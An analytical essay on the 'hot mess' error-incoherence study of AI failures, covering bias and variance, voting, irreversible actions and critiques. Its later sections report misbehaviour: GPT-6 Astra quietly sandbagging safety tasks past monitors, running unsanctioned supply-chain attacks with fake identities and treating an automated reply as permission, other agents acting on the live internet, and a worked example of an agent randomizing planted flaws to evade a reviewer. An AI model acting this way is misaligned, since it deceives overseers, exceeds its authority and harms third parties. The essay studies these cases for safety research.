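so error-incoherence rises whenever bias falls faster. Suppose, for illustration, that bias and variance start out equal, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$. A model ten times as large has 50% of the original squared bias and 63% of the original variance. Its total error is 43% lower, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 56%. For Qwen3, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones.

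Wrong answer keys could explain some of the difference between easy and hard questions. Suppose 2 of 100 easy questions have a wrong key, and models of every size give the same answer to them in every run and are marked wrong. On the other 98, a small model gets each question right in 90% of runs and a large model in 99%, and when either model misses a question, it always gives the same wrong answer. Under the squared-error formula, error-incoherence falls from 75% for the small model to 33% for the large one. It falls because the large model makes so few mistakes that the faulty keys account for most of its measured error, not because its mistakes are more consistent. Hägele and colleagues assume that all keys are correct, so their experiment can't show how large this effect is.

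They repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 but not for Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it also tended to rise with size, with small differences between the two error measures. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 sometimes failed to give a readable answer, in which case they recorded equal probabilities for all the options. A model that fails this way in every run has no variance, so frequent failures could make smaller models look more consistent than they are. Qwen3 did not have this problem.

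The paper's abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM considers this a selective description of mixed results that lean towards larger models being less incoherent. In the results he discusses, the error-incoherence of Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise to him. The team's own summary is more cautious than the abstract and calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

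Comparisons between commercial models add little, because Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini differ in much more than size, and their ranking changes from task to task. In the earlier survey of 60 entities, people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organizations. But only eleven people did the ranking, and they were not judging how well repeated runs agree.

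In a fit of Qwen3's error-incoherence to both reasoning length and model size, incoherence changed much more with length than with size. The larger models did not consistently reason for longer or shorter than the smaller ones. But the fit compares questions of different difficulty, so it adds no evidence that length is the cause.

### What the study leaves open about temperature

The Qwen3 models ran only at their recommended temperature of 0.6, and no appendix varies it. One appendix separates the effect of resampling from that of changing the example questions in the prompt, by counting how many GPQA questions received at least one different answer, but it doesn't show how either effect changes with length. The study therefore can't separate sampling noise from a model's own uncertainty.

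Lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 should remove most of the disagreement between long runs if rare unlucky draws derail them, but leave most of it if they disagree because the model faces close decisions. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was a thousandth as likely as the leading one becomes a millionth as likely. But if two options have probabilities of 55% and 45%, these change only to about 60% and 40%, and runs will still disagree.

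*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) ran a similar test on much shorter tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite applied a set of rules to decide whether to approve or remove contested items. It judged 100 cases 1,000 times each at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Half of the cases had looked unstable in an earlier evaluation, and at every temperature the study's measure of spread was 1.5 to 1.6 times as high for these as for the stable cases. The study argues that this ratio would have moved towards 1 if sampling noise were the main cause, and concludes that ambiguity in the cases causes most of the variation.

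The steady ratio suggests that some cases are inherently less settled than others. It doesn't show how much of the variation comes from sampling, because a change in temperature could increase the spread of both groups by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. At temperature 0.1, the model made the same decision about each case in all 1,000 repetitions, although its reasoning was unstable in half of the cases. Error-incoherence based on those decisions would have been zero, so at a low temperature, a measure of final answers can miss a lot of variation in how a model reaches them.

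A temperature experiment would also need to account for changes in length. In a small check in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 20% more reasoning on mathematics problems at temperature 0.6 than under greedy decoding, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. If the same happens with Qwen3, raising the temperature would make runs more variable and also move some into the longer half. Researchers would need to compare runs of similar length at each temperature.

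### Evidence from other studies

No one seems to have directly replicated the length result since the paper came out in February 2026, although the team released its code and data. Studies of related questions have mixed results, partly because they measure consistency in different ways.

Two of the studies emphasize repeated mistakes. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that models' wrong answers to a question often concentrate on one option, more so in models designed for reasoning. This can be true even if reasoning also makes failures less consistent. A model that is right in 60% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40% has perfectly concentrated wrong answers, but its error-incoherence is 60%. The study's baseline is also easy to exceed because it assumes that wrong answers spread evenly, while some wrong options are usually more tempting than others.

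*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage applications, asks each question with two different sets of documents. After an error on the first version, an error on the second was 10.7 times as likely for a Gemini model, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 times for a Mistral model. The study concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs. But differences in difficulty between questions can produce equally high ratios. For example, suppose a model guesses at random on 10% of questions, with a 50% chance of error, and has a 1% chance of error on the rest. If its two attempts at each question are independent, an error on the second version is still about 12 times as likely after an error on the first. No question in this example has a consistent wrong answer, and error-incoherence is 57%.

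Studies of agents offer more support for a link with length, or at least with complexity. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software such as accounting systems, reports that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks in one application. On an expense-reimbursement task, Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen could not repeat it reliably. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, so a long task can also produce a consistent failure. Each model had only three runs, so these comparisons illustrate differences in consistency more than they measure them.

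The study attributes the variation to early differences that compound as a workflow continues. Other experiments also find that runs diverge early. Mehta had agents built on four models answer 200 questions ten times each. The Llama agent's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also found early divergence in 1,140 runs of six models. Its agents usually chose the same tools in the same order and varied mainly in the details of their calls. Only differences in the choice or order of tools predicted whether a task succeeded.

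Early divergence fits the idea that a long run gives an initial difference more time to affect the outcome. It fits less well with the idea that inconsistency comes mainly from small random changes spread evenly along the run. None of these agent studies split error into bias and variance or matched tasks for difficulty, so they can't show whether length itself makes failures less consistent. Interrupting runs at fixed points would also help by showing whether an agent's final outcome is predictable soon after the first action that differs between runs.

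## Can voting, checking or more reasoning keep long runs consistent?

If long runs fail because errors go uncorrected, correcting them along the way should make runs last longer. Researchers have tried voting, self-checking, note-taking and longer reasoning, with results ranging from a million correct steps in a row to no gain. The results depend largely on whether repeated attempts go wrong in different ways and whether anything catches an error before it takes effect.

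### Why voting works only on inconsistent errors

Suppose a model answers a question three times and a program takes the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and there is only one wrong answer to give, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

| Error rate of one answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
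| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |

Voting favors the answer a model gives most often, so it helps on questions where the model's error rate is below 50% and hurts on questions where it is above 50%. An average error rate over many questions doesn't show how much voting will help. If a model has a 10% chance of error on every question, a majority vote over three independent samples lowers its error rate to 2.8%, but if it always misses the same tenth of the questions, voting gains nothing.

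When a question has more than two possible answers, voting can work even if most runs are wrong, as long as the correct answer is the most common one. If a model is right in 40% of runs and gives each of three wrong answers in 20%, a vote over enough runs will almost always pick the right answer.

A high error-incoherence therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help. One model in the earlier worked example gave the correct answer in 10% of runs and each of three wrong answers in 30%. Its error-incoherence was 40%, but voting would lower its accuracy from 10% to nearly zero.

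### Averaging answers and allowing more reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested a relative of voting. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each of them a list of probabilities for the options, and averaged the lists in groups of up to 32. They then treated each group's average as one answer and compared ten non-overlapping groups of the same size. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the group size, and bias stayed the same. If a single answer has squared bias $B$ and variance $V$, the error-incoherence of the averaged answer is

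$$\frac{V/E}{B + V/E} = \frac{V}{EB + V}$$

If $B$ and $V$ start equal, groups of 32 reduce error-incoherence from 50% to 3% and total error by 48%. Larger groups could hardly reduce total error further, because nearly all of the remaining error is bias.

Statistical theory guarantees this result for independent answers and squared error, so we learn little from it about o4-mini in particular, but it does show that error-incoherence depends on how a system uses a model's answers as well as on the model. Averaging can also be less effective than voting. If a model is right in 60% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%, the average stays near 60% regardless of the number of runs, while a majority vote over enough runs is almost always right.

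Another possible remedy is more reasoning, which users can control by setting a budget. The budget was low, medium or high for o3-mini and o4-mini and ranged from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for all the models except Claude Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence fell even though higher accuracy on its own tends to raise it, at least when each run gives a single answer. Hägele and colleagues believe larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

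This is compatible with the finding that runs which happened to be longer were much less consistent. Changing the budget changes how much a model may reason on every run, but at a fixed budget, a run may be long because something went wrong in it. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| | Runs that go smoothly | Runs that hit a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 1,000 tokens, 90% agree | 3,000 tokens, 60% agree |
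| Large budget | 2,000 tokens, 92% agree | 6,000 tokens, 70% agree |

Longer runs agree less within each row, but within each column the larger budget makes runs both longer and more consistent. Similarly, the hospital patients who take the most medicine are often the sickest, even if the medicine works.

### A million steps without an error

The longest error-free run reported so far in this line of work comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and failed with more.

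Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a thinking mode, and made separate calls for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program passed these to the calls for the following move, which included no earlier history.

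For each move, the program collected replies until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. If a reply is correct with probability $p$ and there is a single wrong alternative, the whole run of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

The next table applies this formula and the team's cost formula to the 20-disk puzzle. It gives the lead needed for at least a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

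| Error rate of one reply | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Without voting, the chance of success at an error rate of 0.1% would be about $10^{-456}$. The vote lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps at the same error rate would require a lead of 4.

In their only run of the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3, which required more than three million calls. All million moves were correct. The model would certainly have failed alone, so the result supports the idea that errors accumulate only when nothing removes them. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. But the team changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fresh context contributed.

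The number of moves per call matters because votes have to match. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, only about 0.004% of replies would be entirely correct. By the team's formula, the whole puzzle would then cost roughly 17,000 times as much as with one move per call.

Voting also needs some randomness. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, three votes on the same prompt would be identical. The team drew the first reply at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1, and even this low setting usually kept errors from coinciding. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong in both runs.

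Some errors did coincide over the full puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps, but this happened on many more in a test with a generous length limit and automatic repair of badly formatted replies. The program therefore discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, versus about 0.1% for shorter ones.

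That gap is relevant to the question of naturally long runs, because each move is about as hard as any other. In one reply that ran to 2,048 tokens, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of the second smallest. It concluded that there were three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and reasoned in circles until it reached the limit. In this case, the early mistake made the reply long. A single transcript can't show how common this is, but discarding long replies makes sense whether mistakes make replies long or length leads to mistakes.

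One step needed 18 votes. In the published wrong replies for that step, the model read a stack from the wrong end and proposed an illegal move, placing disk 13 on top of disk 2. These replies recorded the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes for the wrong move. The correct reply won, and its lead grew as the team drew more samples. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move even if every reply had proposed it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes this kind of redundancy from checks that settle an answer by logic.

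Few tasks suit this method as well as this one. Someone has to know the strategy in advance and divide the work into steps, everything that matters has to fit in a short prompt, and the right reply has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one. In a small follow-up, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplications. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards less scripted work, though multiplication also has a known method and one right answer.

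### Why other remedies gained less

Voting helped much less on Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. They wanted to know whether large models are more reliable because redundant circuits average out errors, in which case combining many samples from a smaller model might average out errors too. At each turn they took a majority vote among replies from Gemma 3 12B, using about as many tokens in total as the model needs to reason step by step. Accuracy improved only slightly, staying below that of a larger model without reasoning and far below that of Gemma 3 12B with reasoning.

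The likely reason is that the samples shared their errors. In the Hanoi experiment, each reply included written reasoning about one position, whereas Gemma had to answer immediately, with the earlier conversation in view. If it can't reliably look up a number and add it in one step, taking more samples won't fix that. A wrong total that wins the vote also becomes part of the history used for all later samples. Sinha and colleagues don't report how often the samples agreed on a wrong total, and they tested only this one model, so this explanation is a guess.

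Prompting models to verify their previous total at every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, had mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Deleting old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B had in its context, the longer it kept the running sum correct. Updating the sum requires only the latest total from earlier turns, which may be why a shorter history helped here but not in Mittal's experiments.

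An agent could instead write down what it needs. Khanal and colleagues gave their ten models a tool for saving notes, which the program then inserted into the prompt at every step. On the two groups of longer tasks, no model's partial-credit score improved. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58. The study counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but three models each lost 0.03, and it counts two of those as harmed and one as unaffected.

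Khanal and colleagues blame the overhead, since each note uses up a step and lengthens every later prompt. Their runs were limited in both steps and input tokens (120,000), so notes might do less harm under looser limits. A mistaken note would also reappear at every later step, which could increase the influence of earlier errors, though the study didn't examine the notes for this. The result counts against one simple design, not against written records in general. The Hanoi program also passed a written record from step to step, but it put each new record to a vote before replacing the old one.

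The same study recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, and calculates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. The calculation is wrong because every part has to succeed. If a long task consists of four short ones, each with a 92.9% chance of success, the agent completes all four only 74% of the time, compared with 79.8% without splitting. Splitting helps when something corrects each part before the next one begins.

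### Actions that cannot be undone

In the Hanoi experiment, a rejected move wasted only a model call, because the program settled each vote before it updated the position. Hägele and colleagues argue that agents acting in the world often lack this protection. Many actions are irreversible, and an agent usually can't reset its surroundings to try again, so they consider averaging over attempts impractical for such work. They did not test this argument.

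Irreversible actions limit some remedies more than others. Running a whole task several times and choosing the best result requires a fresh copy of the starting state for each run. This is possible for a coding agent, because a program can copy the code, but an agent that has emailed a supplier can't unsend the message. Repairing errors afterwards requires an action that undoes the damage.

Voting on a proposed action before carrying it out requires neither, since the proposals are only text. But it needs a way to tell when two proposals are equivalent, which is easy for disk moves and harder for emails or shell commands. It also fails if every proposal rests on the same false belief, for example that a database holds only test data.

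Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, and 5% of its steps are irreversible. The table shows its 50% horizon with and without protection.

| Protection | Fatal errors per step | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps |
| The agent repairs every reversible error | 0.05% | 1,386 steps |
| It also takes three votes before irreversible steps, and errors are independent | 0.0015% | about 46,500 steps |
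| The same, but half of the errors recur in every vote | 0.025% | about 2,700 steps |

Even if an agent could repair every reversible error, its irreversible steps would still limit its horizon. Taking three votes on those steps alone would add 10% to the number of calls and extend the horizon more than thirtyfold, but most of that gain would disappear if half of the errors were consistent across votes.

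Making fewer steps irreversible helps with both kinds of error. One failure that Hägele and colleagues cite is a coding tool wiping a software company's database in 2025. A recent backup lets someone undo such a deletion, whether the agent would make the mistake once in a thousand runs or in all of them.

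## Does an inconsistent failure rule out a misaligned goal?

An agent that deletes a database in one run out of twenty may have made a slip or may have been carrying out a plan. Hägele and colleagues take the inconsistency of model errors as a sign that future AI failures will mostly be slips. Critics object that error-incoherence can't be used to distinguish slips from plans, and a short calculation shows that they are right about misbehaviour that either happens in a run or doesn't.

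### From a hot mess to industrial accidents

The argument goes back to an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of Hägele's co-authors. A common worry about advanced AI is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In a well-known story, a paperclip company tells a superintelligent machine to maximize production, and the machine overthrows governments to cover the Earth in factories. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a machine would have to be "supercoherent" as well as intelligent, meaning much more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution.

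He doubted that intelligence brings coherence. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He wrote that when language models did something unexpected, it was ill-conceived and depended on the phrasing of the prompt or the random seed, and they were almost never following a clear goal of their own. He first tested this idea with a survey, in which people judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. He called it a pilot study because it relied on the subjective judgements of a small group of people with similar backgrounds. The raters also differed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence, which made him wonder what the coherence question had measured.

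Sohl-Dickstein also listed ways his conclusion could mislead. A system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, so a more intelligent system could be less coherent and still more effective. A system with 10 units of capability and 80% coherence applies 8 units to its goal, while one with 100 units and 30% coherence applies 30. People may also see an intelligent entity as incoherent because they can't follow its plans.

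Hägele and colleagues reasoned that competent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias and nonsensical action as variance, so their 2026 study measured these instead of relying on people's judgements. Variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned and acted for longer, and larger models didn't reliably have a smaller share. The researchers therefore expect capable systems on long tasks to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they steadily pursue a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

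They make one large exception, for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They write bias as a sum of two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ was almost zero in their own tasks. Where the training objective is poor, they expect it to dominate eventually, because better training reduces variance and $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ but not $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Both can cause consistent, purposeful failures,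 so the prediction that failures will be accidents applies only to goals that nobody trained for.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one that moves from state to state, and notes that systems which minimize a single fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's answer that systems which produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both because training doesn't pick systems at random. At most, the argument shows that training a model to pursue a goal coherently takes effort. AI companies are making that effort because they want agents that can finish long tasks.

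### What the critics object to

Several objections to the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* concern harm more than coherence. A comment in an online discussion summarized the essay as arguing that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, and that weaker agents are therefore safe, because more powerful agents are less coherent. The comment called this argument obviously wrong. The summary is a little unfair, because Sohl-Dickstein did warn of accidents and of systems that are effective despite their incoherence. But it does identify a gap, since people can be a great danger to animals that pursue simpler goals more consistently. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, whether or not it is a hot mess.

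RobertM's main objection to the 2026 paper is that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the error. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, although it hardly ever errs. The low bias does show that the model's average behaviour on the tested tasks is close to what its developers wanted. But an unintended goal might change the model's behaviour only on other tasks, which the ratio doesn't cover.

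The ratio can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can make consistent errors without having a misaligned goal. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, has an error-incoherence of 0. David Johnston replied that the paper is about highly capable systems, so rocks are irrelevant. That is fair, but capable models can also repeat an error in every run because they have learned a false fact. Their error is then all bias, even though no unintended goal caused it.

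Another commenter pointed out that good strategies are often random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, so the best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Someone who compared the moves across games would see a lot of variance, even though the player made no errors. This objection applies when misbehaviour is a move in a game against an overseer. It doesn't apply directly to the study's main experiments, which compare answers with a key or run unit tests on code.

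Suppose a coding agent makes 100 changes, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each planted flaw. An agent that plants a flaw in every change will almost certainly be caught. An agent that plants flaws in five changes chosen at random has a 33% chance of avoiding detection, and on average four of its flaws get through. If each change counts as a run, this second agent's error-incoherence is 95%, even though it varies its behavior on purpose.

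RobertM also complains that the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", models that behave well during tests to hide what they would do later. Such a model's test errors could come entirely from its limited ability and vary as much from run to run as any other model's, so it would look "incoherent" but friendly. Its misaligned goal would add no bias, because the model would not act on it until the test was over.

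Sohl-Dickstein's essay raised the same possibility, arguing that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a supercoherent misaligned model might seem cooperative until its goal clashed with people's interests. But a model can have both visible random errors and a hidden goal, and then we can't infer anything about the goal from the errors. Tests can miss concealed behaviour in practice. According to *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026), GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

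### The case for the inference

Johnston starts from a claim central to many arguments about AI risk, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, training makes a model generally capable but does little to determine its goals. Such a model, if it had the wrong goal, would normally take the best route to it every time. Johnston's example is a program that learned to run to the right in a platform game instead of collecting a coin, which is a very consistent failure.

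If models stay error-prone in unfamiliar situations instead, there is no reason to expect their failures to be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against the claim about capabilities. Johnston makes an exception for situations where random behaviour works at least as well as any fixed choice, which includes the case of the agent that hides its flaws from a reviewer.

He also considers a model that picks a goal at random and then pursues it. He thinks it would be unstable, because a system that keeps so little information about its goal would probably pick a different one the next day and make no progress.

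This argument is good for a system that has to carry a goal from one day to the next, but weaker for a language model within a single run, because every token the model samples stays in its context. A randomly sampled token could start the model on a plan, and the model would then keep following the written plan, just as the Vending-Bench agents stuck to a false premise for hundreds of messages. Another run might start differently and stay harmless, so outcomes would vary between runs even though each run pursued one aim throughout.

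Johnston himself thinks a well-calibrated summary would call the study "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. RobertM expects both bias and variance to shrink as models improve, and he sees no reason to change his estimate of the risk because deceptive models could exist whichever shrinks faster. They still disagree about whether deceptive models would reveal themselves through consistent errors, which the study didn't test.

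### What changed in the paper

Ethan Perez, another of Hägele's co-authors, replied that the team agreed with some of the critique. He said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He named two other kinds of coherence the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are closely related. He also agreed that some of the writing, especially the blog post, overstated what the results imply for alignment, and he promised revisions.

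The revised texts partly fulfil that promise. Hägele and colleagues call the measure "incoherence" in the abstract of the conference version and "error-incoherence" in the later version of the paper. The new name makes clear that the measure concerns errors, but keeps the word that caused the confusion.

RobertM's critique quotes the original blog post, so readers can compare it with the revised version. The original called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and the revision calls them "a piece of evidence". The revision also replaces a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph on the method's limits. The method needs well-defined targets, so it can't measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

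That paragraph concedes much of the critics' case, but the paper's main inference hasn't changed. The abstract still predicts that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but "are less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal", and the conclusion still predicts that failures on complex tasks won't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal.

### A purposeful act in a fraction of runs

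Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of its runs on one task. Score a run as 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so that the target is 0 and the average score is $r$. Then

$$\text{bias}^2 = r^2, \qquad \text{variance} = r(1-r), \qquad \text{error} = r^2 + r(1-r) = r$$

and therefore

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{r(1-r)}{r} = 1 - r$$

The result contains only the rate of misbehaviour, so it can't be used to distinguish between kinds of misbehaviour that occur equally often. An agent that mistypes a path and deletes the wrong folder in 5% of runs scores 95%, the same as an agent that finds the backups, disables them and then deletes the data in 5% of runs.

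Under the error-incoherence measure, any act that happens in less than half of the runs counts as mostly incoherent, and the rarest acts score highest. If safety training cut a model's rate of deliberate sabotage from 30% to 3%, its error-incoherence would rise from 70% to 97%. The model would look less coherent when it had only become safer. With the Kullback-Leibler version of the measure, every rate below 50% would score close to 100%.

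Sampling settings can also change the error-incoherence score without changing the model. If a single sampled token determines whether a run is harmful, and the harmful token has a probability of 60% at temperature 1, the score is 40%. Perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would always pick the harmful token and lower the score to 0, although the harmful runs may follow the same plan in both cases.

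More detailed scoring helps less than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator records which of $n$ equally common kinds of misbehaviour occurred and uses the squared-error formula for several options. Then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = 1 - \frac{r}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

A model that misbehaves 5% of the time has an incoherence score of 95% if it always misbehaves in the same way, and 97% if it does so in five different ways. Only this 2-point gap separates a repeated plan from unrelated accidents, and a modest error in the estimated misbehaviour rate could hide it.

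### An unrequested attack in 29% of runs

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, provides a real case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's models that watched for attacks beyond the assigned task. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing reached a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such activity in GPT-6 Astra.

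Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the percentage of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope. The other columns of the table are calculated from that percentage.

| Model | Runs with a completed attack | Error-incoherence, $1-r$ | Chance of at least one attack in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
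| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 71% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | undefined, no error | 0% |

A high error-incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model's failures were accidents. Most of GPT-6 Astra's error was incoherent, as was an even larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the runs don't look like accidents. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and used them to deceive simulated developers. Unlike the two older models, which never asked for permission, it often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

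Unrelated slips are very unlikely to produce a sequence like this. If an attack took five steps and the model had an independent 5% chance of drifting into each one, it would complete about 3 attacks in 10 million runs. A completion rate of 29.2% would require a chance of about 78% at each step.

The 71% figure assumes that all the runs repeated a single scenario. If the attack rate differs between scenarios, the true error-incoherence is lower, because some of the variation is between scenarios rather than between runs of the same one. A model that attacked in every run of 29.2% of the scenarios and never in the rest would score 0. The same overall rate is therefore compatible with any score from 0 to 71%, and none of these scores would indicate whether the attacks had a purpose.

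Purposeful behaviour within a run doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal of its own. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI attributed the unsanctioned behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing the objective it had been given. On that account, the attacks were an unacceptable way of doing the assigned job. The instructions may also have left some room for misunderstanding, but that can't explain every attack, since Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI had explicitly limited the test to a list of local components.

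AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A simulated test therefore can't give a reliable rate for real use, although Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

The rates of real incidents are hard to interpret. In an earlier evaluation, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The pooled rate is 8%, which would give an error-incoherence of 92%. These pooled figures don't describe any of the individual models, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

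### Looking for a purpose in the failures

Evaluators can learn more by checking how often the failed runs end the same way. If a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 runs, it matters a great deal whether it disabled the same safeguard in all five or broke five unrelated things. This comparison excludes the successful runs, which dominate error-incoherence when failures are rare.

Researchers have already compared wrong answers to questions in this way, as in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. AISI does a simple version for agents by counting how often one kind of completed attack recurs. But recurrence alone doesn't establish a goal, because a false belief or a bug in the controlling program can also cause the same failure repeatedly. The method also requires knowing which failures to look for. AISI based its test on earlier incidents and calls detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent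 and open problem.

Another approach is to follow the direction in which a run departs from its task. Suppose each step moves an agent a small distance $\mu$ towards some other goal, on average, and adds independent random movement with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ steps, the average departure is $n\mu$ and the variance between runs is $n\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2\mu^2 + n\sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

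With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, this gives 91% after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. A steady pull is hard to see in a short run but outweighs the noise in a long one, because random movements partly cancel out while the pull adds up.

Probably the best argument for Hägele and colleagues' inference is that a steady tendency towards the wrong outcome should have made errors more consistent as runs grew longer, but they became less consistent. This argument covers only tendencies that affect the measured outcome, and most unintended goals don't favour any particular answer to a science question or fix for a software bug. It also doesn't cover a model that starts down a harmful path in only some runs, for which the formula $1-r$ applies whatever the length of the run.

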